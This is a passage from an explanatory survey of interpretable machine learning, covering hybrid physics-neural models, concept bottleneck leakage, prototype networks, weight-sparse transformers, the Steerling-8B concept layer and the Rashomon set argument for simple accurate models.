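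A weak baseline can make a network's speed-up look much larger than it is. In a hypothetical case, a network solves a two-dimensional flow in 1 second, while the standard solver takes 100 seconds but is much more accurate. Making the solver's grid four times coarser in both directions and its time steps four times longer cuts its work by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so it takes about 1.6 seconds. If it is then about as accurate as the network, the network is only about 1.6 times faster.

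This criticism concerns networks that solve known equations. A network that supplies a missing growth rate or friction term isn't an alternative to a solver. NeuralGCM's forecasts were also compared with the European Centre's, which are among the best in the world.

### When the network absorbs the physics

The main objection to hybrids is that the learned part may not stay in its place. Suppose the builder of the pendulum model doesn't know its length, so the strength of gravity's pull becomes a free number k. The builder also suspects that friction depends on position and gives the network the angle as well as the speed:

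dω/dt = −k sin φ − N(φ, ω).

The true k is 9.81. But training could just as well end with k = 8 and a network that returns the friction plus 1.81 sin φ. The two errors cancel, and the predictions are the same at every moment. No film of this pendulum can tell the two versions apart, however long or sharp it is. The same goes for any model of the form f(x; k) + NN(x) with an unrestricted network, since changing k to k′ makes no difference if the network changes to

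NN′(x) = NN(x) + f(x; k) − f(x; k′).

The learned k of 8 does no harm if the model is only used to predict this pendulum, but it misleads anyone who takes it as the true value. A pendulum twice as long should have half the k, so an engineer using the readable part of the model as intended enters 4. The network still adds its 1.81, which makes the total pull 5.81 instead of 4.905, and the predicted swing is about 8% too quick.

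Yang, Liu and Lai (2025), in *A unified framework for equation discovery and dynamic prediction of hysteretic systems*, describe the problem for structures in earthquakes. A steel frame that has bent once pushes back differently the next time, a kind of memory called hysteresis. Engineers write

m x″ + c x′ + kx + αz = u,

where x is the displacement, u the shaking and z a hidden variable that carries the memory. If a flexible network stands in for the equation of motion, it may absorb part of the hysteresis when the shaking and the sensors provide too little information. Yang and colleagues conclude that the physical meaning of equations recovered in this way "must be assessed rather than assumed".

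This is a problem for supporters of hybrids, who prefer them to plain networks because part of the model is readable. If the constants in that part can drift without affecting the predictions, a good test score doesn't show that they are right. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes the point about machine learning in science generally. When many variables stand in for causes that researchers can't measure, incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations equally well, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation shows that researchers have found the true mechanism.

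### How to keep the parts separate

The simplest remedy is to measure separately whatever one can. The builder can use a ruler to fix k at 9.81 before training, so that the network learns only the remainder. This depends on an accurate measurement. If the builder reads 95 centimetres instead of 100, k becomes 10.33, and the network offsets the error without any warning.

Restricting the network's input to speed also keeps it from imitating gravity, because the pendulum passes through each speed on both the left and the right, where sin φ has opposite signs. But this restriction assumes that friction doesn't depend on angle. If the bearing does grip at one angle, the model can't represent this, and the error ends up in k or in the friction curve.

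Yuan Yin, Vincent Le Guen and colleagues proposed in 2021 to choose, among all the versions that fit the data, the one with the smallest learned part. In the pendulum's case the average square of the network's output is roughly

average of friction² + (9.81 − k)² × average of sin² φ,

because friction and sin φ are nearly uncorrelated over whole swings. This is smallest at k = 9.81, which is correct. Now suppose there is also a weak spring in the hinge that pulls the pendulum back by about 0.5 sin φ. The smallest network leaves the spring to the known part, and k comes out as 10.31. So the method gives physics the credit for anything that resembles it, which is only sometimes right.

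Better experiments can separate effects that no penalty can. If a machine shakes a weight on a spring steadily at frequency Ω, the acceleration is always −Ω² times the displacement, so the data determine only the combination k − mΩ². At Ω = 2, a mass of 1 with a stiffness of 10 gives 6, and so does a mass of 2 with a stiffness of 14. At Ω = 3, the first pair gives 1 and the second gives −4, so testing at a second frequency distinguishes them. Yang and colleagues use a related idea, keeping z as a separate quantity in the model and taking their first estimates of mass, damping and stiffness from gentle shaking, when hysteresis hardly matters. They say only that this reduces the ambiguity in practice. Researchers can't run such experiments at will on the climate or on patients, so this remedy is least available where hybrids might be most useful.

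Fitting a formula to the learned part can undo some absorption. If the formula for N contains 1.81 sin φ, a physicist will recognise gravity and add the 1.81 back to the 8. The predator equation above has the same weakness, because U₂ depends on y and could absorb part of the term −δy, but a stray multiple of y in the formula would reveal this. This approach only works if the formula search succeeds and somebody recognises the absorbed term.

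When none of this settles the value, the builder can at least report its uncertainty. Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, argue that these models are only as reliable as the uncertainty estimates for their parameters and predictions, since the network and the constants are fitted jointly. A builder could train the pendulum model fifty times from different starting weights. If k ranges from 7 to 12 with equally good predictions, nobody should quote a single value for it. Agreement between runs is less informative, because all fifty may share a bias from the same penalty or the same starting value for k.

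The most convincing check is to change the real system and see whether the constant changes as theory requires. If k halves when the pendulum's length doubles, it probably represents gravity, but if it falls from 8 to 3.1 rather than to 4, it doesn't. Researchers should do this, or something equally demanding, before publishing a constant from a hybrid model as a finding about nature.

### AI that helps build the known part

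All of this assumes that somebody has already written the mechanistic equations, which is often the hard part in biology. Métayer, Ballesta and Martinelli (2025), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Digital Twins in Biomedical Research*, describe how a modeller reads the literature, writes equations for the reactions in a cell and fits the constants by hand. This is slow, and two modellers may produce different models of the same cell. Automatic methods that do well in physics struggle with biological data, which are noisy and sparse and omit many relevant molecules. Métayer and colleagues expect progress from hybrids that combine known types of reaction, estimates of uncertainty, and neural networks or language models that bring in existing knowledge, though they find that the networks and language models still need to become more reliable.

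In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, researchers with a grant from the company, set out a programme in which AI helps scientists constrain, build and interpret models. The AI can then be used to produce a mechanistic model without having to remain inside it as an opaque part.

In earlier work from 2020, Pedro Gonçalves, Macke and colleagues constrained models of nerve cells by running simulations with many different settings and training a network on the results. Given a real recording, the network returns the whole range of settings that could have produced it. The nerve-cell equations stay fully readable, because the network only helps to fit them. In a model of a small circuit that controls part of a crab's stomach, they found that very different settings produced almost the same rhythm. An ordinary fit would have returned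 only one of these settings.

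## The case for neural networks built to be readable

A hybrid model needs equations, and nobody has an equation for getting from the pixels of an X-ray to a diagnosis. A scoring system doesn't help either, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Some researchers would therefore use a neural network for images, text and other raw data, but force part of its computation through units that people can name, such as "bone spurs" or "opening bracket". Much of the network can stay opaque, as long as each prediction depends on something a doctor or programmer can check.

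### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the best-known design in 2020. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. A neural network φ takes the input x, say an X-ray of a knee, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each concept on a list that the builder has chosen. A second function ψ, often just a weighted sum, turns these scores into the prediction:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c).

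As a made-up example, let the severity of arthritis be 1.5 × "bone spurs" + 2 × "narrowed joint". If the network scores the two concepts 0.9 and 0.2, the predicted severity is 1.35 + 0.4 = 1.75. A radiologist who sees that the joint is clearly narrowed can change the 0.2 to 1, and the prediction rises to 3.35. The radiologist can't tell how the network got 0.2 from the pixels, but can check that score against the image.

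Training needs images that somebody has labelled with the concepts as well as the outcome, and it uses two losses:

Loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss.

The concept loss penalises the network for missing the bone spurs, the prediction loss penalises it for getting the severity wrong, and λ sets their relative weight. In joint training, the builder minimises both losses at once. In sequential training, the builder first trains φ on the concepts alone and then fits ψ to φ's scores. In independent training, the builder trains ψ on the true concept labels, and ψ receives φ's scores only when the model is in use. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

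### What a concept score can carry besides its name

Critics object that a score labelled "bone spurs" may also contain information about other things, a problem known as leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a network that scores handwritten digits on only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". Suppose the second stage has to decide whether the digit is odd or even. The true concept labels are enough to get 3s and 4s right. The other eight digits are all labelled "no" for both concepts, and half of them are odd, so the best possible accuracy with these labels is 60%. But an 8 looks a little like a 3, and a 9 looks a little like a 4. If the network gives the 8 a score of 0.04 for "3" and the 9 a score of 0.06 for "4", the second stage can learn to tell them apart and beat 60%. A person reading those scores would see only that neither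 digit is a 3 or a 4.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that this happens even when the concepts are unrelated to the task, and even when the network learns them before anyone has specified a task. It happens because a graded score reflects how far a case lies from the boundary between yes and no. For example, yes-or-no labels for "north of the equator" and "east of Greenwich" place a city in one of four quarters of the globe, but graded scores for the same concepts work like latitude and longitude, so a second stage could use them to pick out Brazil. Joint training makes this worse because the prediction loss rewards φ for putting anything useful into the scores.

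*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where c stands for the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ for the graded scores and H for the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, in bits. In the odd-or-even example, the uncertainty given c is 0 for 3s and 4s and 1 bit for the other eight digits, an average of 0.8. If the graded scores settled the answer for half of those eight, 0.4 bits would remain and the leakage would be 0.4. Scores can also leak information about each other, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes from leakage about the task. The score for "bone spurs" might partly reflect whether the joint is narrowed, for instance.

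Ordinary testing doesn't reveal any of this. Leakage doesn't directly harm performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, and may well improve it. The paper proposes training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second does better, the predicted scores must contain extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) shows that two models can do about equally well on ordinary tests while leaking different amounts. Leakage does harm when somebody relies on the concept names. A radiologist who changes a score from 0.2 to 1 also erases whatever else the 0.2 encoded, so the corrected prediction may be worse than the original.

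The simplest fix is to round every score to 0 or 1, which makes the 8 and the 9 identical again. But rounding also discards the network's uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. Independent training helps in a similar way, because the second stage is trained only on 0s and 1s and never learns to use small differences. *Promises and Pitfalls* covers three other fixes: sequential training, spare unnamed units to absorb the extra information, and a step that removes correlations between concepts. None of them prevents leakage completely. The tree-based method uses decision trees to find and limit leakage.

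An incomplete list of concepts limits every repair. With only "3" and "4" on the list, no leak-free model can exceed 60% accuracy. Adding the other eight digits solves the problem, but nobody has a complete list of what matters in an X-ray. The builder can either accept lower accuracy or add an unnamed channel and report how much information passes through it.

### Prototype networks

Another design needs no list of concepts. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues published in 2019, identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. A network first converts the photograph into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. Every species has several prototypes, which are lists of the same kind. For each prototype, the program finds the closest patch and calculates

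similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. A weighted sum of the similarities gives each species its total.

Training moves patches closer to the prototypes of their own species and further from those of others. The builder then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph, so that users can look at it. The explanation for a prediction is that this bird's wing looks like the wing in that photograph. The mammogram system that Grote discusses works similarly.

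The weakness is that two patches can be close as lists of numbers without looking alike to a person. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues made changes to photographs that people could not notice, and got the network to match a bird's head to a prototype of a belly. They also showed that traces of JPEG compression could affect the similarity scores. This is more worrying in practice because it can happen without tampering, when images are simply saved in different ways.

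Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed a partial solution. They change one property of a photograph at a time, such as its colour or texture, and record how far the similarity falls. If it falls only when the colour changes, they can tell the user that the match depended on colour. This method covers only the properties that somebody thought to test. It is also a post-hoc explanation, which the model was meant to make unnecessary.

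### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Most language models are transformers, networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Their individual units are hard to label because each responds to a mixture of unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

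In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed most of the connections in their models, because a unit with only a few connections can't easily take part in many concepts. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping a smaller share as training went on. The sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000.

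The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of units that can do the task while all the others stay frozen at their average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. When the researchers froze the circuit and left everything else running, performance collapsed, so the models were using these units.

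The circuit that closes strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit, with 7 units and 4 connections, determines whether the model closes one list or a list within a list. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues saw that the average must shrink as a list gets longer. Two marks average 0.2 among 10 tokens, but 0.02 among 100. They predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a plausible story about the circuit,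 because it could easily have been wrong.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. They only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. The method is still partly post-hoc, because the builder restricts the model's form in advance but people have to name the units and explain the model after training. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

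Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team doesn't expect the method to produce a leading model. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve on both counts, but the team has struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

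They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the quotation-mark unit in the sparse model and used a bridge to translate that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

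### Steerling-8B

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the concept bottleneck to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it generates text by filling in masked tokens, which it does in blocks of 64. The researchers work for Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result because its Clarity platform runs on the model (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*).

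Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs used other language models. One attached about 500 million tags to 44 million passages. A program then grouped similar tags, dropped the incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model used those concepts to label the whole training corpus.

To check the concepts, the team showed people lists of words typical of each one. In 55% of responses, people thought the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison, people rated the machine's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for human-written names. That comparison covered only 34 concepts, and it tested how well the names fit the word lists, not how well they describe what the trained network does with the concepts.

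The concept layer sits between the network's last layer and its output. It splits the final internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, u is the sum from 101,196 further concepts that the network discovered by itself, and ε is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, the score of every possible token splits exactly into the same three parts. In a made-up example, the token "penalty" might score 6, with 3 from named concepts (mostly "football"), 2 from discovered concepts and 1 from the remainder. The user can see that "football" raised the score, but not how the 32 layers below detected that the passage was about football. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that the entire model is understandable.

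The remainder, h − k − u, is whatever the two groups of concepts fail to capture. The three parts therefore always add up to the original state, and no information has to pass through a named concept, so the layer is closer to a decomposition than to a true bottleneck. To stop the network from relying on the remainder, training switches it off at random and pushes the discovered concepts to account for what the named ones miss.

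Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of the output at 87.6% and the remainder's at 12.4%. The 87.6% includes the discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output comes from the named ones. The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the named concepts contribute +5, the discovered ones −4 and the remainder +1, the concepts' share is 90%, although the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

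It is unclear how much the model needs the remainder. When the team trained a smaller model without one, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept it. But Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that deleting the remainder from the finished model made little difference on several tasks. Both results could hold if the remainder mainly helps during training.

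The discovered concepts make up three quarters of the total, and they get their names only after training, from the tokens that each one promotes. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists British spelling and broken Unicode among them. For these concepts, the user is back to a post-hoc explanation. (Each output draws on at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts, and a later section asks whether people can read a model with so many in total.)

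Leakage can affect the named concepts too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The calculated contribution would be correct, but the name would be incomplete. To counter this, they replace the predicted concepts with the true labels, always at the start of training and half of the time later. A language model rated the match between concept names and the tokens those concepts promote at about 2.6 out of 5 in a trial without the later replacement, compared with 3.7 with it. The finished base model scores 3.77. This rating can show that "sports" promotes sporting words, but not that the concept carries nothing else.

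Turning a concept up and reading the output is a more direct test of whether it does anything. On scales from 0 to 2, the resulting text scored 1.25 for presence of the concept and 1.06 for quality. When the team instead described the concept in the prompt of an earlier version, the scores were 0.91 and 1.59. The concepts do influence the text, but turning them up makes it less fluent.

### What the concept layer costs

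Madsen and colleagues trained two types of small language model, each with and without the concept layer, to test whether making models readable hurts performance more as the models grow. They report that their runs covered three orders of magnitude of compute, and they conclude that the layer imposes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty".

The evidence that the performance penalty is "fixed" is weaker than the evidence that it is manageable. Madsen and colleagues fit the lowest loss at each compute budget C with a power law, C^α. Adding the layer changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for models that generate text from left to right, and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. Taken literally, this would mean that models with the layer improve faster as compute increases and eventually overtake those without it. Madsen and colleagues think the new exponents are probably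 too steep, because the layer handicaps the smallest models. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

The listed compute budgets for the small models range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which is worse than predicted but fairly close for such a long extrapolation.

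The table gives average benchmark scores, in per cent, for Steerling-8B and open models of similar size. The averages cover seven tests for the base versions and six, some of them different, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
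| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that the base version of Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of its peers' average, although the peers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The peers average 57.8, and the base model scores 6.2 points, or 11%, lower. After instruction training, the gap grows to 26%, and Steerling-8B beats only LLaMA2.

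These figures can't show how much readability reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data and compute. The missing comparison is between Steerling-8B and an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same text with the same compute but no concept layer. Steerling-8B's main training run took about three weeks on 320 graphics processors, and training the second model would take about the same.

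## Does an accurate simple model usually exist? The Rashomon set argument

Steerling-8B's developers accept that a concept layer makes a language model somewhat worse. But for tabular data, Rudin argues that a simple model about as accurate as the best black box probably exists, even if nobody has found it yet. The argument starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it.

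### Breiman's two claims

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. The first, which he put at 98% of the profession, assumes that the data came from a particular kind of random process, such as a linear equation plus random error, and estimates that process's constants. The second, to which Breiman belonged, treats the process as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts new cases.

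One of Breiman's arguments against the first culture was that many models usually fit the same data about equally well. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations typically come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. Neural networks show it too. Breiman trained a small one 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. (Such models can also disagree about which variables matter, a problem for a later section.)

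Breiman's second claim, the "Occam dilemma", was that simple models are usually less accurate. The evidence included a comparison of single decision trees with random forests on ten datasets. In recognising letters of the alphabet, for example, the tree got 12.4% wrong and the forest 3.4%. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

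Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect undermines Breiman's claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict. If a great many different models are about as good as the best one, some are likely to be simple. Rudin thinks Breiman missed this because his simple models were linear equations and trees built by the greedy algorithm CART. A linear equation can't represent a risk of re-arrest that falls with age and then levels off, whereas a generalised additive model can.

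Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman much the same in a published comment. He had found that models with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well on test data, and that an additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections. Breiman replied that the Fair Isaac model was an exception.

### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give "many good models" an exact meaning. For a class of models F and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

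R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ },

where L̂(f) is a model's training error and f̂ is the model in F with the lowest one. If the best tree in a class gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is 0.05, the Rashomon set contains every tree that gets at most 25% wrong.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that lies in this set, |R(F, θ)| / |F|. If 30 trees out of 1,000 are good enough, the ratio is 3%. For classes with infinitely many members, such as linear equations, the ratio compares volumes instead of counts.

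The Rashomon ratio depends on how the researcher describes the model class. A model that uses age in years and one that uses age in days may be the same model in different units. Semenova and colleagues therefore also define a pattern Rashomon ratio, which counts models as one if they make identical predictions on the data.

They distinguish the set above from the true Rashomon set, which uses the error on unlimited new data instead of the training error. The true set matters more to anyone who will use the model, but nobody can compute it.

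### Two existence theorems

The first theorem imagines that somebody forms a small class by picking models at random from a large one. Suppose the large class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. One random pick misses the good models with probability 0.99, and 526 picks all miss with probability of about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. So the small class almost certainly contains a good model. Semenova and colleagues calculate how large the small class must be for other shares:

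| Share of the 100,000 models that are good | Models to pick at random |
|---|---|
| 5% | 104 |
| 2% | 262 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 0.5% | 1,051 |
| 0.1% | 5,156 |

With these numbers, the theorem's full guarantee holds with probability of at least 99%, which also allows for bad luck in the training data. The guarantee is

L* − b√((log|F₁| + log(2/ε))/2n) ≤ L̂₁ ≤ L* + γ + b√(log(1/ε)/2n).

Here L* is the lowest true error in the large class, L̂₁ is the lowest training error in the small class F₁, and γ is the margin that defines a good model. The largest possible loss is b, there are n training cases, and ε is the chance of unlucky data. With 526 models, n = 10,000, L* = 20%, γ = 0.05, b = 1 and ε = 0.005, the lowest training error in the small class lies between 17.5% and 26.6%. Most of the gap between 20% and 26.6% comes from γ, so a "good" simple model may make five more mistakes per hundred cases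 than the best complex one, a difference that led to five deaths in the earlier hospital example.

Semenova and colleagues call this set-up artificial, since nobody would choose a simple class at random. They hope that real simple classes are spread fairly evenly through complex ones. In the theorem, "simple" also means only that the small class has fewer members, so the 526 models could be as complicated as any others in the large class.

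The second theorem replaces random picking with two assumptions. One is that the loss is smooth, meaning the losses of two models a distance d apart differ by at most K × d, for some constant K. The other is that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ. If the whole ball of radius δ around a good complex model lies inside the Rashomon set, the simple model in it is good too. If the set has room for 40 such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least 40 simple models.

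The argument depends mostly on the assumption about closeness. If K is 1, δ is 0.02 and θ is 0.05, the best complex model has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most 0.02 higher, well within the margin. This holds however large the Rashomon set is. The size of the set determines how many simple models there are, but it affects whether there are any only when the neighbours are too far away for smoothness alone to keep them within the margin. People who believe in the Occam dilemma doubt that simple models come close to the best complex ones, which is what the argument assumes.

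Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, defend the assumption that an accurate simple model usually exists. They point out that shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and that any boosted collection of trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that single tree can be enormous. If 100 small trees each split once, on a different yes-or-no variable, the equivalent tree could need up to 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. The equivalence is therefore no reason to expect an accurate five-level tree to exist, although Rudin and colleagues report that such trees often perform about as well as boosted ones on tabular data.

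The smoothness assumption also fails for a simple count of mistakes, because moving a score from 0.499 to 0.501 can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and datasets in common use. The theorems make an accurate simple model plausible, but a hospital can't use them to establish that one exists for its own records.

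### From noise to simplicity

Both theorems are useful only if large Rashomon sets are common. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives label noise as a reason to expect them. When two people with identical records have different outcomes, no model can predict both correctly. The argument from noise to simple models has four steps.

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and then chance flips each outcome with probability 20%. The model is now wrong if it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or if it was right and the outcome flipped. That makes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of the loss, p(1 − p) for an error rate p, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

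2. More variance means more overfitting. With 1,000 training cases, the measured error of this model would typically miss its true error by about 0.9 percentage points before the flips and 1.4 after them. Among thousands of candidates, training then tends to select models that were merely lucky.

3. The analyst notices the poor results on held-out data and switches to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets and found that the gap between training and validation accuracy widened. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, then favoured shallower trees.

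4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 40 trees that ask one question and 12,960 full trees with two levels of questions. If 4 of the first kind and 100 of the second are good, the number of good trees has grown, but their share has fallen from 10% to 0.8%. Semenova and colleagues proved that the ratio falls with depth under certain assumptions, and they found the same pattern in 19 datasets, using trees for some and linear models for others.

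Once the analyst reaches a class with a larger share of good models, they can look for an even simpler class, as the 2019 theorems suggest.

Noise also seems to enlarge the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and found that, on average, the number of good trees with at most four levels rose with the noise. The good models' predictions also tended to become more varied, though not on every dataset. They say the evidence for this link is mainly experimental and that they have no full proof.

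The path is weak at steps two and three, which depend on having limited data. The main term in the 2023 paper's bound on overfitting grows with √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the loss and n is the number of cases, so more data can offset more noise. An analyst with ten million records may have no reason to switch to a simpler class of models.

Noise also can't make a simple model accurate if the underlying pattern is complicated. For example, suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of ten switches are up, except that chance reverses the result 20% of the time. A decision tree that checks all ten switches has 1,024 leaves. It is right in 68% of new cases even if the analyst has seen each combination only once, and in 80% with plenty of data. Any tree that checks at most nine switches in each case is right only half the time, because an unchecked switch could always reverse the answer.

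Yet a person who thinks of counting the switches can state the rule for the lamp in one line, even though the best model looks very complicated to somebody who searches among decision trees.

Rudin and colleagues go too far when they say that one can tell from the presence of noise alone, before seeing the data, whether simple and accurate models exist. Rudin states the claim more carefully in 2025, requiring both enough noise and a class of simple models that can approximate the complex class. The second condition fails for the lamp if the simple class consists of short trees. It may hold for most real tabular data, but only experience with such data can show that.

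### The evidence from 52 datasets

Semenova and colleagues looked for this pattern in 52 public datasets, 38 for predicting categories and 14 for predicting quantities. On the 38 category datasets, they compared five algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests and boosted trees. They couldn't count every model these algorithms might produce, so they estimated the Rashomon ratio among decision trees with seven levels by sampling 250,000 trees in each round of testing.

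Where the Rashomon ratio was largest, the five algorithms had training accuracies within about five percentage points of one another, and all of them did nearly as well on new data. The algorithms sometimes also performed alike where the ratio was small, so similar performance doesn't imply a large ratio.

All 52 datasets also showed all or part of the same curve. As the class of models grows, the lowest training error first falls while the Rashomon ratio holds steady or rises. Then the error levels off and the ratio drops steeply. Semenova and colleagues call the bend between the two parts the Rashomon elbow, and suggest choosing the class of models found there. In their tests, that class did at least as well on new data as the more complex classes. The choice resembles picking a formula from the Pareto front in symbolic regression.

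These results are good evidence that simple models often match the accuracy of complex ones on ordinary tabular data, but much weaker evidence that the first theorem explains why. The "large" ratios in the experiments were about 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%, whereas the table above uses ratios between 0.1% and 5%. At 10⁻³⁷%, a random selection would need about 5 × 10³⁹ trees to be almost sure of including a good one. Semenova and colleagues rightly note that including absurd models in the class makes the ratio artificially small, but this also means that the ratio partly depends on how someone defined the class.

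### Finding the good models

A simple, accurate model may exist but be hard to find. Finding the best sparse decision tree is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. CART avoids this difficulty by building trees greedily, but Rudin and colleagues report that it rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different parts of the data. Breiman compared forests with CART trees, so his results are weak evidence of how well the best trees of the same size would perform.

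On the FICO credit data, the whole-tree optimiser GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf decision tree with about 72% accuracy, roughly the same as boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, went further with TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list every good sparse tree for a real dataset. With only ten yes-or-no variables, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees of up to four levels, so TreeFARMS can't check them one by one. It gives each tree a score,

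score = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

and keeps every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best.

TreeFARMS saves time by ruling out whole families of trees that can't qualify. Suppose the best score is 0.20, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, so the cut-off is 0.22. A partly built tree has six leaves, and its finished leaves misclassify 17% of all cases. Even if the unfinished leaves made no mistakes, the score would be 0.17 + 0.06 = 0.23, so TreeFARMS can discard this tree and every tree grown from it.

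A second shortcut uses cases with identical inputs. If ten borrowers gave the same answers and three of them defaulted, any model that uses only those answers must get at least three of the ten wrong. TreeFARMS adds these unavoidable mistakes to the scores of unfinished trees, which lets it discard more of those trees.

For the COMPAS data, with λ at 0.005 and a cut-off 15% above the best score, there are about 10¹² good trees. The 15% is relative, so if the best score were 0.35, trees scoring up to 0.40 would count as good. Many of these trees could be near-copies of one another, but a judge or scientist who dislikes one still has many others to choose from. Software lets people browse a small selection, such as the best 1,365.

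*VAR* (2025) reports that researchers can enumerate the whole Rashomon set for decision trees and generalised additive models, but can only sample from it for rule lists and neural networks.

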